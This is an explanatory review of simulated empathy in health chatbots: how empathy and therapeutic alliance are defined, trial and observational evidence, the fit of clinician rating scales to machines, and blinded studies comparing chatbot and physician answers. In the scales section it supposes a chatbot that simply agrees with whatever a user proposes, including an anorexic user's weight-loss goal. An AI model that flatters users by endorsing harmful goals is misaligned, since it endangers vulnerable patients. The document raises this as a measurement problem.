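# Simulated empathy in health chatbots and its measured effects on patients

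## Clinical empathy, therapeutic alliance and the chatbots that imitate them

A health chatbot is a computer program that converses with people, usually in text, about their symptoms, treatment or state of mind. Many sound caring. Simulated empathy is machine output that has the form of empathic communication, whether or not the machine feels anything. In *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025) collected 15 studies that compared chatbots' answers with those of doctors, nurses and other health staff, and 13 of the studies reported significantly higher empathy ratings for the chatbots. Those ratings measure perceived empathy, which is how empathic a reader or user judges a response to be. They don't show whether perceived empathy improves anyone's health, and the main reason to expect that it might is research on human clinicians.

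Suppose a patient writes, "I've had headaches for three weeks and I keep thinking it's a brain tumour. Should I be worried?" One possible reply is, "Three weeks of headaches would wear anyone down, and it's natural to fear the worst. Tumours are a rare cause of headache. Do yours wake you at night, or come with weakness or changes in your vision? If so, see a doctor today."

Most of what reads as empathy in this reply is in the first sentence. *Unlikely Storyteller*, a study of medical advice written by language models, distinguishes two ways to express empathy without a face or voice: supportive statements, which acknowledge a worry or offer reassurance, and validation, which presents the emotion as understandable and legitimate. The remark about three weeks of headaches is support, and "it's natural" is validation. The question about night waking also suggests interest in this particular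 patient. Without the first sentence, the reply would probably seem curt, but its medical content would be the same.

### The parts of clinical empathy

In everyday use, empathy includes sharing another person's feelings. Definitions in health care mostly require only that the practitioner understand the patient's emotional experience and communicate that understanding, as Howcroft, Benford and colleagues (2026) explain in *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings*. They quote the psychoanalyst Theodor Reik, who complained in 1935 that the concept "has come to mean so much that it is beginning to mean nothing". The term is still used loosely, including in chatbot research. In *Empathic Conversational Agent Platform Designs and Their Evaluation*, Sanjeewa, Iyer and colleagues (2024) reviewed 19 papers on empathic chatbots for mental health and found an explicit definition in only five.

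Clinical empathy means that a clinician understands a patient's situation and feelings, communicates that understanding to them and acts on it helpfully. *Rapid Assessment of Therapeutic Empathy (RATE)*, which presents a one-question empathy scale, lists six components that recur across published definitions. A written reply can show some of these components much better than others.

| Component | What the clinician does | What a written reply can show |
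|---|---|---|
| Exploring | Asks questions and listens | The questions, and whether they fit what the patient wrote |
| Understanding | Tries to take the patient's perspective | Indirect signs, such as an accurate paraphrase |
| Shared understanding | Says it back to the patient and checks it | The paraphrase; the check needs another message from the patient |
| Feeling | Engages emotionally with the patient | A statement of concern, which a writer can produce without any concern |
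| Therapeutic action | Takes steps to help | Advice; an examination or a referral happens elsewhere |
| Maintaining boundaries | Respects the patient's views and choices | Wording that leaves the decision with the patient |

Definitions differ most on feeling. Some require only concern, while *RATE* treats the cognitive and emotional sides as inseparable. Action is less disputed, and both the patients and the practitioners interviewed for *Patient and Practitioner Perspectives on the Definition and Measurement of Therapeutic Empathy* counted responding to the patient's needs as part of empathy itself. So a person who scores a single chatbot reply for empathy is scoring the right-hand column of the table, and only the patient could say whether the paraphrase was accurate.

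### Therapeutic alliance

Psychotherapy researchers have a second concept, the therapeutic alliance, for the working relationship between therapist and client. The standard account comes from the psychologist Edward Bordin, who divided the alliance into goals, tasks and bond. *Practitioners' experience of the working alliance in a blended cognitive–behavioural therapy intervention* explains that therapist and client first agree on what the client wants to achieve, then choose activities that could get the client there, and that the bond grows out of shared work, liking, trust and respect. A client with depression might want to return to work (the goal), agree to plan one activity outside the house each day (the task), and trust the therapist enough to admit skipping it (the bond).

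An alliance therefore requires more than kind wording. The headache reply could score well for empathy, but it contains no agreed goal and no history of working together, so there is no alliance yet for a stranger to rate. An alliance is more plausible with a chatbot that someone uses every day for a month. Bordin described the alliance as a relation between a person who seeks change and a "change agent", and *How do users of a mental health app conceptualise digital therapeutic alliance?* uses this wording to justify applying the idea to smartphone apps. Communicating by text does not seem to prevent an alliance either. *Responsible Relations*, a review of therapy that human therapists deliver in writing, reports that therapists doubt they can build an alliance online, yet clients in internet-based cognitive behavioural therapy rate it at least as highly as clients who meet their therapist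 in person.

### How the machines produce the language

The first well-known program of this kind was ELIZA, which the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1966. Its most famous script imitated a therapist in the style of Carl Rogers, who reflected clients' statements back to them. ELIZA looked for keywords and rearranged the user's sentence, so it might answer "my head hurts" with "Why do you say your head hurts?" Weizenbaum was dismayed to find people confiding in it. Decades later, Timothy Bickmore set out to build programs that would form such relationships with users. In 2005 Bickmore and Rosalind Picard reported a month-long experiment with Laura, an animated exercise adviser. Some participants used a version that made small talk and expressed empathy, while others used one that kept to the task. Those with the sociable version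 liked and trusted Laura more and were keener to continue, but they did not exercise more than the others. This difference between how people feel about a program and what changes in their health has been a problem for the field ever since.

Laura was a rule-based chatbot, meaning that it selected from replies people had written in advance. Sanjeewa and colleagues describe two later systems of this kind. One estimated the level of emotion in the user's message and followed a decision tree to a matching scripted reply. The other, EMMA, inferred the user's mood from the phone's sensors, assigned a wellbeing exercise, and drew an emotionally expressive phrase at random from a prepared set. The original Woebot, a chatbot launched in 2017 to teach techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy, also relied on replies written by its staff. Sanjeewa and colleagues list Woebot among chatbots that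 use machine learning, which is compatible with scripted replies because software can learn to classify a user's message and then select a reply that a person wrote. A person can check every line of a script before a patient reads it, but the script may not have a suitable reply to a message that nobody foresaw.

A generative chatbot uses a large language model to compose each reply. Developers first train the model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing, which includes many comforting messages as well as medical text. They then show people alternative answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They usually use these choices to train a second model that predicts human preference, and adjust the chatbot towards answers that this model scores highly. Finally, the company that runs the service adds standing instructions, such as to acknowledge feelings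 before giving advice. The resulting chatbot can respond to the details of a patient's message, such as the timing, the illness and the fear, in a way that no scriptwriter could have planned for. Its warmth comes from the raters' preferences and the company's instructions, and ordinary preference training does not involve checking whether a patient recovered.

### What empathy does in human care

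The strongest evidence that empathy helps patients should come from randomised trials, but there are few. *Effects of empathic and positive communication in healthcare consultations* (Howick, Moscrop and colleagues, 2018) found seven. *Improving Empathy in Healthcare Consultations*, which re-examined the same seven, reports that they compared patients of practitioners trained in empathy with patients of practitioners without that training. The patients had chronic pain, irritable bowel syndrome, anxiety or distress from cancer, and one trial studied people visiting primary care. Across pain, anxiety and satisfaction, the pooled standardised mean difference was −0.18 (95% confidence interval −0.32 to −0.03), where a negative value means improvement.

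A standardised mean difference is the gap between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. It lets researchers combine trials that used different questionnaires. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. Bishop, Becque and colleagues (2025) calculated one when planning the trial they report in *Clinical and cost-effectiveness of communication skills e-learning for primary care practitioners*. They took one point on a 0-to-10 pain scale as the smallest worthwhile difference and assumed a standard deviation of 3.3, which gives 1 ÷ 3.3, or about 0.3. Six months into the trial the actual standard deviation was about 2.3, and this smaller spread would raise the standardised value of the same one-point difference to 0.43.

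A confidence interval shows how precisely a study has estimated an effect. If researchers repeated a study many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95 in every 100 intervals would contain the true value. The interval that Howick and colleagues report barely excludes zero and is compatible with anything from almost no benefit to about a third of a standard deviation. In the pain trials, according to the University of Oxford's summary, greater empathy reduced pain by an extra half point on a ten-point scale, but patients would need a reduction of one to two points for the change to be clinically relevant. Howick also warned in the summary that many of the trials were small and the quality of evidence was often low.

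In the same review, reassurance had a larger effect than empathy. Across eighteen trials, practitioners' encouragement of positive expectations had an effect of −0.43 on psychological outcomes, mostly pain. The comparison is indirect because empathy and reassurance were tested in different trials, but on these figures the headache patient may benefit more from reading "tumours are a rare cause" than from the sympathetic opening.

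Bishop and colleagues then ran a much larger test, with 233 practitioners and 1,682 patients in 53 general practices in England and Wales. Practitioners in half of the practices took a short online course in empathy and realistic optimism, averaging 81 minutes. They became more confident in their skills, but their patients did no better. Among patients with muscle or joint pain, the two groups differed by 0.06 of a point on the pain scale, with a 97.5% confidence interval from −0.19 to 0.31 (slightly wider than the usual 95% interval because the trial had two main outcomes). That range includes zero and rules out a benefit of a full point. However, patients also noticed no more empathy in the trained practitioners, rating them 39.2 out of 50, compared with 39.6 for the untrained ones. The trial therefore cannot show whether empathy that patients do perceive would relieve their pain.

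Observational studies based on patients' perceptions find larger differences. Licciardone, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Physician Empathy and Chronic Pain Outcomes*, followed 1,470 American adults with chronic low back pain for a year. After adjustment for other differences, patients who rated their physician very empathic reported average pain of 6.3 out of 10, compared with 6.7 among those who rated their physician less empathic. The standardised differences in pain, disability and quality of life ranged from 0.21 to 0.30, which is small but larger than the associations for opioids or spinal surgery in the same patients. However, the study did not assign patients to physicians. Those with less empathic physicians were more likely to smoke and to have a history of depression, and patients in less pain may rate their doctor more highly. The gap between the groups also did not generally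 widen over the year, as it might if the benefits of empathy accumulated, although the study was not designed to detect such a trend.

In *Role of GP empathy on patient-reported outcomes in telephone consultations*, patients who gave their doctor high empathy scores had odds of being satisfied that were 36 times higher after a face-to-face visit, and 20 times higher after a telephone call, than those of patients who gave low scores. Associations this large suggest that the empathy and satisfaction questionnaires partly record the same opinion. Still, the telephone result shows that the link does not depend on seeing the doctor's face.

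Psychotherapy has the longest record of research on empathy. Elliott, Bohart and colleagues (2011) combined 59 samples with 3,599 clients and found a correlation of 0.31 between therapist empathy and outcome, which means that the two share about a tenth of their variation. *The Therapeutic Alliance in Digital Mental Health Interventions for Serious Mental Illnesses* calls the relationship between alliance and the results of face-to-face therapy "modest but reliable". A later finding matters more for chatbots because it concerns a technique that ELIZA could already copy in 1966, reflecting the client's meaning back in a sentence. *Empathic reflections by themselves are not effective* (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2023) found that, across 43 samples, therapists' use of such sentences had virtually no relation to how well therapy worked. Elliott and colleagues conclude that timing, delivery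 and adjustment to the client matter instead.

### What the control group receives

The trials of clinicians compared empathic consultations with usual care. In chatbot trials, the control group is often a waiting list, whose members get the chatbot only after the study ends. The choice of control group can change the result a great deal. In a hypothetical trial, both groups start with an average of 15 points on a depression questionnaire, with a standard deviation of 5. The chatbot group falls to 10 and the waiting list, with the passage of time, falls to 13. The difference is 3 points, or a standardised difference of 0.6. If the control group is instead an active comparator, which receives another intervention such as a self-help booklet, and it falls to 11, the difference shrinks to 1 point, or 0.2, although the chatbot group improved by the same amount.

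Comparing a chatbot with waiting or with a booklet shows whether the chatbot is better, but not whether empathy is the reason. To isolate the effect of empathy, researchers would need a less common control, in which the same chatbot gives the same advice without empathetic sentences like the one that opened the headache reply.

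## Whether scales made for clinicians can measure a machine

An experiment of that kind would also need a measure of how empathic each version of the chatbot seemed to its users. Sanjeewa and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of empathic mental health chatbots and found that only five evaluated the chatbot's empathy directly, through ratings or interviews, and only one collected opinions from both users and experts. They want future studies to use standardised scales. The obvious candidates are scales long used in medicine and psychotherapy, but a score of 42 out of 50 may not mean the same for a piece of software as it does for a doctor.

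### The main instruments

| Instrument | Who fills it in | Items and scoring | Original setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARE measure | The patient, after a consultation | 10 items, total 10 to 50 | General practice in Scotland |
| Jefferson Scale of Empathy | The clinician, about themselves | 20 items, total 20 to 140 | Medical education and patient care |
| Jefferson patient scale | The patient, about their doctor | 5 items, total 5 to 35 | Family medicine in the United States |
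| WAI-SR | The client, about the therapist | 12 items, each 1 to 5 | Psychotherapy |
| PETS | The user, about the system | 10 items, averaged in two parts | Interactive technology in general |
| Chatbot Compassion Quotient | Readers of the chatbot's answers | 9 prompts, each answer rated 1 to 5 | Answers from chatbots and health professionals |

Patients use the Consultation and Relational Empathy (CARE) measure to rate their doctor from "poor" to "excellent" on ten items, from making them feel at ease to making a plan of action with them. Researchers in Glasgow and Edinburgh developed it in more than 3,000 consultations in richer and poorer parts of the west of Scotland, and wanted its wording to be meaningful to patients of any social class (Mercer 2004, *The CARE Measure*).

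The two Jefferson scales are named after the medical college in Philadelphia where Mohammadreza Hojat and colleagues wrote them. *Exploration and confirmation of the latent variable structure of the Jefferson scale* explains that half of the statements in the clinician's version are negative, so that a doctor who agrees with everything does not get a high score. The patient's version has statements such as "My doctor is an understanding doctor". For *Patient perceptions of physician empathy, satisfaction with physician, interpersonal trust, and compliance*, Hojat, Louis and colleagues (2010) posted this version to patients of 29 family doctors and got 535 usable replies, a response rate of 20%. Patients who like their doctor are probably more inclined to answer.

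The Working Alliance Inventory, Short Revised (WAI-SR) has four items each for goals, tasks and bond. Robert Hatcher and Arthur Gillaspy published it in 2006 after shortening a 36-item psychotherapy questionnaire. Researchers have since given it to chatbot users, although Malouin-Lachance, Capolupo and colleagues wrote in *Does the Digital Therapeutic Alliance Exist?* (2025) that they knew of no standard concept for defining and evaluating an alliance between a person and a chatbot.

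Two newer tools are meant for machines. PETS, the Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale, has six items on emotional responsiveness and four on understanding and trust. *Empathy AI in healthcare* (Muthukumar, 2025) introduced the Chatbot Compassion Quotient, in which a chatbot responds to nine prompts, on tasks such as delivering difficult news or easing someone's frustration, and people rate how compassionate each response is. Thirty people rated the responses in that study. Compassion differs somewhat from empathy. According to Howcroft and colleagues, patients describe compassion as going further because it adds an intention to relieve suffering.

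### Which items fit a chatbot

The short explanation in brackets after each CARE item shows what a patient would have to believe about a chatbot to rate it. Some items can be used unchanged. "Explaining things clearly" means answering the patient's questions fully and not being vague, which a patient can judge as well in a chatbot's reply as in a doctor's. The same is true of being positive, which includes honesty, and of encouraging patients to look after their own health without lecturing them. Making a plan of action mostly applies too, since a chatbot can set out the options and ask which one the patient prefers, though it usually can't order a scan. Among the WAI-SR items, those on tasks are the easiest to apply, because a user can tell whether the exercises offer new ways of looking at a problem and seem likely to help.

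Other items still make sense for a chatbot, but the answers reflect something different than they would for a doctor. The explanation of "really listening" includes "not looking at the notes or computer as you were talking". A doctor who scores high on this has made an effort to pay attention, probably with other patients waiting, whereas a chatbot has nothing to distract it. "Letting you tell your story" includes not interrupting, but a typical text chatbot can't interrupt, because it doesn't reply until the user presses send. Feeling at ease may also have a different cause. Mercer's explanation refers to a doctor who is friendly and warm, while some people are at ease with a chatbot because nobody is there to judge them.

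The WAI-SR items on goals change in a similar way. Agreement between a client and a therapist is informative because either of them could have refused. A chatbot that accepts whatever the user proposes would get the highest score for agreement. If someone with anorexia proposes to lose another five kilos, a good therapist will disagree, and the score for shared goals may fall.

The remaining items assume that the clinician is a person. One CARE item covers interest in the patient as a whole person, and another covers care and compassion, explained as "seeming genuinely concerned, connecting with you on a human level". A chatbot could meet the "seeming" part of that description but not the "human level" part. The four bond items of the WAI-SR assume even more. The client rates whether the therapist likes them, appreciates them, and cares about them even when they do things the therapist disapproves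 of, and whether the two respect each other. Malouin-Lachance and colleagues describe the bond as including "mutual regard", but a chatbot has no regard for the client.

A user who understands this should give the lowest answer to all four bond items, even after months of helpful conversations. Another user might give the highest answer to all four, either to describe how pleasant the conversations are or because they believe the software likes them. That belief would be a reason for concern, but the questionnaire records it as a strong bond.

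CARE lets patients tick "does not apply", but this could distort a chatbot's results by hiding users' objections. Mercer's scoring rules allow up to two such answers, which researchers replace with the average of the patient's other ratings. Suppose a user gives a chatbot 5 on eight items but ticks "does not apply" for listening and for compassion, because they think software does neither. The researchers fill both gaps with fives, and the chatbot scores a perfect 50. If the user also ticks "does not apply" for a third item, such as interest in the whole person, the researchers must discard the form.

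Rewording the items would be the natural remedy, but researchers need permission to do so under the terms on the official CARE Measure website. Reworded items would also need separate testing.

### Why a chatbot cannot rate its own empathy

The clinician's version of the Jefferson scale cannot be used on a machine because its statements concern the respondent's own attitudes and difficulties. *Relationship of trainee dentists’ self-reported empathy and communication behaviors* reproduces one of them: "It is difficult for me to view things from my patients' perspectives." A chatbot can answer "strongly disagree", but it generates that answer as it does any other text, and the company that runs it could reverse the answer by changing its instructions. The answer is therefore not evidence of what the chatbot finds difficult, if it finds anything difficult.

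Muthukumar tried a similar questionnaire, the Empathy Quotient, which has 40 items about the respondent. ChatGPT and Claude responded with disclaimers about empathy in AI. When Muthukumar modified the prompts, they listed the steps of an empathic response. They did not give answers that people could score until Muthukumar described an imaginary situation and asked for an example of what they would say. The Chatbot Compassion Quotient grew out of this change from asking a chatbot about itself to giving it a task.

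Self-report is a poor guide to patients' experience even when the respondent is human. *Investigating the relation between self-assessment and patients' assessments of physicians-in-training empathy* (Bernardo, Cecilio-Fernandes and colleagues, 2019) compared 86 trainee doctors' ratings of their own empathy with ratings from 566 of their patients at three Brazilian hospitals. The trainees' totals on the Jefferson scale correlated at 0.20 with their patients' CARE scores and at 0.15 with the Jefferson patient scale, and neither figure was statistically distinguishable from zero. Hojat and colleagues divided their 29 doctors into thirds by self-rated empathy. Patients gave the top third an average of 30.1 out of 35 and the bottom third 28.8, a difference that could easily be chance.

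### What validation for machines would require

A questionnaire is valid for a given use if its scores mean what researchers take them to mean. Researchers usually start checking this by looking at the pattern of answers. Factor analysis, a statistical method, finds groups of questions whose answers rise and fall together, as they would if a single underlying judgement, called a factor, influenced them all. In Hojat and colleagues' survey, one factor accounted for 84% of the variation in patients' answers to the five statements. Bernardo and colleagues found that CARE also fitted a single factor in Brazil, once they allowed for extra similarity between some items. Patients seem to form one overall impression of a doctor and base their answer to every item on it.

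Chatbot users may judge explaining and caring separately. If enough of them rated a chatbot high on explaining but low on caring, the CARE empathy scale would split into two factors. Its total would then combine two separate opinions, and a chatbot could score higher than a doctor on "empathy" through clear explanations alone.

Factor structures can shift between groups of people too. The clinician's Jefferson scale normally has three factors, and *Psychometric properties and confirmatory factor analysis of the Jefferson Scale* (Tavakol, Dennick and Tavakol, 2011) found that this structure fitted both male and female students in a sample of 853. But *Psychometric properties of the Spanish version of the Jefferson Scale of Empathy* notes that other studies have found different structures. According to *Burnout, Covert Narcissism, and Personality Traits*, the statement about not letting oneself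 be touched by intense emotional relationships among patients and their families belongs to a different factor in Spanish than in English. If translation can move a statement to another factor, replacing the doctor with software might well do the same.

Even with the same factors, a score for a person and a score for a chatbot may not be comparable. For that, the scale needs measurement invariance, which means that people who perceive the same amount of empathy give the same ratings on average, whether they are rating a person or a machine. A common model of a questionnaire item is:

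item score = baseline + (weight × perceived empathy) + error

An item's weight is how strongly it responds to perceived empathy, and its baseline is its average score when perceived empathy is at a fixed reference point. To test for invariance, researchers collect ratings of both clinicians and chatbots and check that the items group into the same factors, then that the weights match, and then that the baselines match. If the baselines differ, average scores can differ even when perceived empathy is the same.

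Suppose patients feel equally well understood by a doctor and a chatbot, and give both 4 on eight of the ten CARE items. The chatbot gets 5 for listening and 5 for letting patients tell their story, because it never interrupts or glances at a screen. The doctor, who is running late, gets 3 for each. The totals are 42 for the chatbot and 38 for the doctor, and a newspaper might wrongly report that patients found the chatbot more empathic.

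Scores should also predict something that matters to patients, preferably something other than their opinions. Hojat and colleagues found a correlation of 0.93 between the Jefferson patient scale and overall satisfaction with the doctor. They present this as support for the scale, but it may be another sign that empathy and satisfaction questionnaires overlap. They also found that patients over 50 whose doctor had recommended a colonoscopy gave an average empathy score of 30.8, compared with 24.7 among those whose doctor had not. As they suggest, the recommendation itself may have persuaded patients that the doctor cared about their future health, in which case the higher score was a result of the care they received.

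Some evidence suggests that a scale adapted to technology can predict outcomes. Malouin-Lachance and colleagues cite research on the Digital Working Alliance Inventory, which covers agreement on tasks and goals in smartphone apps that people use without a therapist. Higher scores predicted more engagement with the app and larger reductions in distress. Researchers can therefore require such scales to predict outcomes, although a prediction doesn't show that the alliance caused the improvement.

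A single question such as "How empathic is this response?" can't meet these requirements. Such questions are common, and Han, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* that comparisons of chatbots and clinicians have relied heavily on unvalidated measures. With only one item, researchers can't examine factor structure, which depends on how answers to different items vary together, or detect whether raters apply a different standard to machines. In Muthukumar's study, longer responses typically got higher ratings, but researchers can't tell from a single rating whether readers found them kinder or just more thorough. A single item might still predict recovery if patients answered it about their own care, but strangers rating replies to someone else's question have no recovery to predict.

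### How researchers have used the scales

*Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations* (Kokita, Haruna and colleagues, 2026) studied answers to questions that dying patients or their families might ask in intensive care. The researchers, doctors at Sapporo Medical University in Japan, reasoned that CARE was developed for face-to-face consultations. Instead of scoring with it, they had raters read a Japanese translation and then give one empathy rating from 1 to 5. This was a sensible precaution, but we can't tell whether a rater was thinking of all ten items or only one.

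The raters often disagreed. Kokita and colleagues report an intraclass correlation of 0.28 for empathy, which means that differences between the texts accounted for only 28% of the variation in individual ratings. The rest came from differences between raters and from chance. Averaging the ratings of the 30 doctors and nurses would, by the standard formula, raise the reliability to about 0.92, where 1 is perfect. The averages can therefore rank the texts consistently, but they don't show which quality of the texts the raters were responding to.

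In *Neural Conversational Agent for Weight Loss Counseling*, Kotov, Carcone and Towner (2024) planned to use all ten CARE items to rate NAOMI, a generative chatbot that counsels people who want to lose weight. Participants would fill in the items after talking with NAOMI for between ten minutes and an hour. This is much closer to CARE's original use than asking strangers to rate a text, because participants rate a conversation they had themselves. But Kotov and colleagues also planned to convert the scores to a scale from 0 to 100 to compare NAOMI directly with human counsellors. Converting the scores does not change the items, so the comparison still assumes measurement invariance. The planned sample of 40 people, in four groups of ten that would each try a different version of the chatbot, is far too small to test that assumption.

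As a check, the protocol called for two trained coders to score the transcripts with a scheme that supervisors use for human counsellors. One of the scheme's four overall ratings is for empathy. If users felt understood but the coders saw little sign of understanding, or the reverse, the discrepancy would be more informative than either score alone.

PETS avoids the references to notes, computers and a human level, but its results can also be hard to interpret. In *Quality, Empathy, and Readability of AI Chatbot Responses to the Survivorship Needs*, Jafarnia, Haff and colleagues (2026) put five questions from young people with melanoma to three chatbots. On a ten-point scale, ChatGPT averaged 6.36 for understanding and trust, and 5.35 for emotional responsiveness. Copilot scored 4.61 and 4.36, and Gemini 4.62 and 4.40. Jafarnia and colleagues take this to suggest that the chatbots are better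 at grasping a person's perspective than at responding to emotion.

That conclusion depends mostly on ChatGPT's scores, and the gap between its two scores varied with the question. When the patient asked how to cope with the fear that the cancer was spreading, the scores were almost equal, at 7.60 and 7.53. When the patient asked about the role of genetics, they were 6.97 and 4.33. A question about genes contains no expressed emotion, so a low score for emotional responsiveness may simply mean that the chatbot answered the question. In the published results, Copilot and Gemini also have identical averages and standard deviations on both parts of PETS for four of the five questions. A copying error seems much more likely than coincidence.

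PETS was built to assess machines, but users need to fill it in. Here, two medical students stood in for patients, and Jafarnia and colleagues did not calculate how far the two agreed.

In their planned review of empathy in health care AI, Howcroft and colleagues separate artificial empathy, which is what a system visibly does, from computational empathy, which is the processing behind it. They will exclude studies that only rate empathy and never specify what it consists of. The review would therefore focus on behaviour, such as whether a chatbot acknowledged the user's fear, which a reader can check without deciding whether the chatbot is empathic.

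### Whether a machine can have an empathy score at all

Better items would not settle whether the speaker's inner state is part of what these scales measure. On one view, it never has been. Nobody examines a doctor's feelings before adding up a CARE form, and a doctor who hides boredom well can score 50. The Brazilian and American comparisons support this view, since patients' ratings had little to do with doctors' self-reports. Hojat and colleagues also cite psychotherapy research from 1972 in which outcomes were related to the empathy clients perceived, not the empathy therapists reported. If patients' perception is what counts in human care, a chatbot they perceive as equally empathic should get the same score.

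This argument is strong but limited, because a questionnaire about doctors' own empathy is a poor measure of what they feel during a consultation. The low correlations show that doctors' self-descriptions don't matter much to patients, but real concern could still affect what a doctor notices, says or follows up.

The bioethicist Karola Kreitmair takes the opposing position in *The Fundamental Fallacy of “Empathic AI”* (2025), arguing that chatbots "are not empathetic, period" and that good care depends on what the philosopher Hegel called recognition, which is more basic than empathy. To recognise someone is to treat them as a person whose reasons count. Kreitmair imagines a patient, Mrs Miller, who may have a diseased heart valve and wants to postpone a test because she has booked a flight to see her son and his new baby. Her cardiologist weighs this reason seriously but still advises her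 not to wait.

Kreitmair argues that recognition has at least three requirements. First, the cardiologist must give it freely. The cardiologist could have brushed Mrs Miller aside, whereas a chatbot is pleasant because of its programming. Second, the cardiologist must be capable of consciousness, because taking another person's perspective requires imagination, and a being that had never consciously imagined anything could not imagine unconsciously either. Third, recognition must be mutual. A patient who screams insults at a nurse wrongs the nurse, but nobody can wrong a chatbot. A reader who doubts that imagination requires consciousness would still have to answer the other two points.

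Kreitmair considers the objection that some patients prefer chatbots, partly because they feel less judged. She replies that acceptance means something only from a person who could have disapproved. She allows that a patient who is booking an appointment needs no recognition, and leaves open the case of people with dementia who may be unable to return recognition. Another objection is that many people would otherwise see a rushed clinician or none. Kreitmair answers that staff shortages don't oblige health systems to offer inadequate encounters and that other remedies may exist. This reply is less convincing, because a patient who needs help immediately cannot wait for another remedy.

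Kreitmair gives the example of Linda, a chatbot advertised by the company Hippocratic AI, which telephones patients with heart failure after they leave hospital. The company published a survey in which nurses and doctors rated Linda above human nurses at getting to know patients as people. The survey included a question on whether respondents felt that Linda cared about them. As far as Kreitmair could tell, they had only watched a demonstration video with an actor as the patient. Even someone who thinks that only the patient's experience matters should reject the result as firmly as Kreitmair does, because no patient's experience went into it.

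Much of the dispute is about what people claim based on a score. "Users gave this chatbot 42 on CARE" is a statement about users, and it could be sound if the scale is suitable. Ratings of a single reply can't show that the chatbot itself is "more empathic than doctors", because clinical empathy includes acting helpfully on what one has understood, which a reader of that reply can't observe. *Evaluating the Presence of Empathic Communication in ChatGPT-Produced Clinical Notes* uses more modest wording. It scores notes for recognisable signs of empathic language, compares neutral with empathic instructions to the same model, and treats the result as linguistic imitation.

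Responsibility is easier to investigate than consciousness. *Why care resists coding* warns that simulated empathy can feel supportive while obscuring who is responsible within the care relationship. A patient who gets wrong advice from a kind doctor knows whom to complain to, but with a chatbot it could be the developer, the hospital or nobody, and the kind wording doesn't show which. Han and colleagues propose that services assess this directly by finding out whether patients understand the AI's role, feel respected, and can reach a clinician.

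## Blinded ratings of written answers

Most claims that chatbots are more empathic than doctors come from one type of experiment. Researchers collect questions from real patients and the answers that doctors or other health staff wrote. They put the same questions to a chatbot and delete phrases that would reveal the author, such as "I'm an artificial intelligence". Then they show both answers, in random order, to people who don't know which is which and who score each one for empathy. The researchers compare the average scores.

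Because the raters don't know who wrote each answer, any difference in scores should come from the text rather than from their opinions of AI. But they are proxy raters, who judge answers to somebody else's question, and in most of these studies no patient receives the chatbot's answer. The design can therefore show how an answer reads, but not whether the person who asked would have felt less frightened, followed the advice or got better.

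### The Reddit study

Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023) began this line of research with *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*. They used r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum with about 474,000 members where volunteers answer medical questions. Moderators check the credentials of anyone who answers as a health professional. The researchers randomly drew 195 questions from October 2022 that a verified physician had answered. The physicians could not have used ChatGPT, because it came out at the end of November. In December, the researchers pasted each question into a fresh ChatGPT session and saved the answer.

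Three members of a team of five health professionals then read each question with both answers. They chose the better answer and rated the quality of the information and "the empathy or bedside manner provided" from 1 to 5. They preferred the chatbot's answer in 78.6% of the 585 evaluations. The chatbot's answers averaged 3.65 for empathy, compared with 2.15 for the physicians'. Of the chatbot's answers, 45.1% had an average empathy rating of at least 4 ("empathetic"), compared with 4.6% of the physicians'.

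One person had splashed bleach in an eye and was afraid of going blind. The physician answered, "Sounds like you will be fine", advised flushing the eye, and gave the number for poison control. ChatGPT said it was sorry to hear about the accident, explained how to rinse the eye for 15 minutes, described when to seek help, and added that blindness was unlikely. The raters gave ChatGPT's answer 4.67 for empathy and the physician's 2.33.

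The raters gave the same two empathy scores for a question about a head injury, but this time rated the physician's information slightly higher (4.67 against 4.33). The physician had listed eight danger signs and told the person to rush to the emergency room if any appeared. All three raters still preferred the chatbot's answer, apparently because its tone or extra explanation outweighed the small difference in quality.

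The five raters also co-wrote the paper, and Ayers and colleagues acknowledge that this could have biased them. However, *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* reports the same result with members of the public as raters. It also reports that when the answers were coded, the chatbot's were found to contain more validation.

### What the pooled result means

By November 2024, Howcroft and colleagues had enough similar studies to combine. Of the 15 studies in their review, they pooled 13, all of which had tested a version of ChatGPT, and found a standardised mean difference of 0.87 in the chatbots' favour (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.20). By their calculation, ChatGPT would have a 73% chance of seeming more empathic than a human practitioner in a head-to-head comparison.

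To see where 73% comes from, suppose that the empathy scores of both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that the chatbot's average is 0.87 higher. Pick one chatbot answer and one clinician's answer at random and subtract the clinician's score from the chatbot's. If we did this many times, the differences would average 0.87. They would also vary more than the scores themselves, because both answers vary. The variances add up (1 + 1 = 2), so the standard deviation of the differences is √2, or about 1.41. The chatbot wins whenever the difference is above zero, so:

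chance that the chatbot wins = Φ(0.87 ÷ √2) = Φ(0.615) ≈ 0.73

Here Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. If the groups didn't differ, the chance would be 50%. At 73%, the clinician's answer is still rated higher more than a quarter of the time. Applying the same formula to the ends of the confidence interval gives 65% and 80%. These percentages are approximate because ratings from 1 to 5 produce many ties and don't form a smooth curve.

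The average also conceals large differences between the studies. The table lists all 13 pooled results according to who wrote the human answers.

| Who wrote the human answers | Chatbot | Standardised mean difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Patient relations officers, replying to complaints | GPT-4 | 2.08 (1.27 to 2.88) |
| Volunteer physicians on Reddit | GPT-3.5 | 1.91 (1.67 to 2.15) |
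| Specialists on a German public question site | GPT-4 | 1.44 (1.13 to 1.76) |
| Physicians on Reddit, explaining blood tests | GPT-4 | 1.44 (1.12 to 1.75) |
| Junior and senior surgeons, on thyroid conditions | GPT-4 | 1.42 (0.85 to 1.99) |
| Mental health professionals on social media | GPT-4 | 0.97 (0.73 to 1.21) |
| Plastic surgery staff, on breast reconstruction | GPT-4 | 0.83 (−0.09 to 1.75) |
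| Physicians answering autism questions online | GPT-4 | 0.80 (0.62 to 0.99) |
| Hospital reception nurses | GPT-3.5, supervised | 0.79 (0.70 to 0.87) |
| Internal medicine staff, replying to their own patients | GPT-4 | 0.48 (0.16 to 0.80) |
| Rheumatologists, on lupus | GPT-4 | 0.23 (−0.06 to 0.51) |
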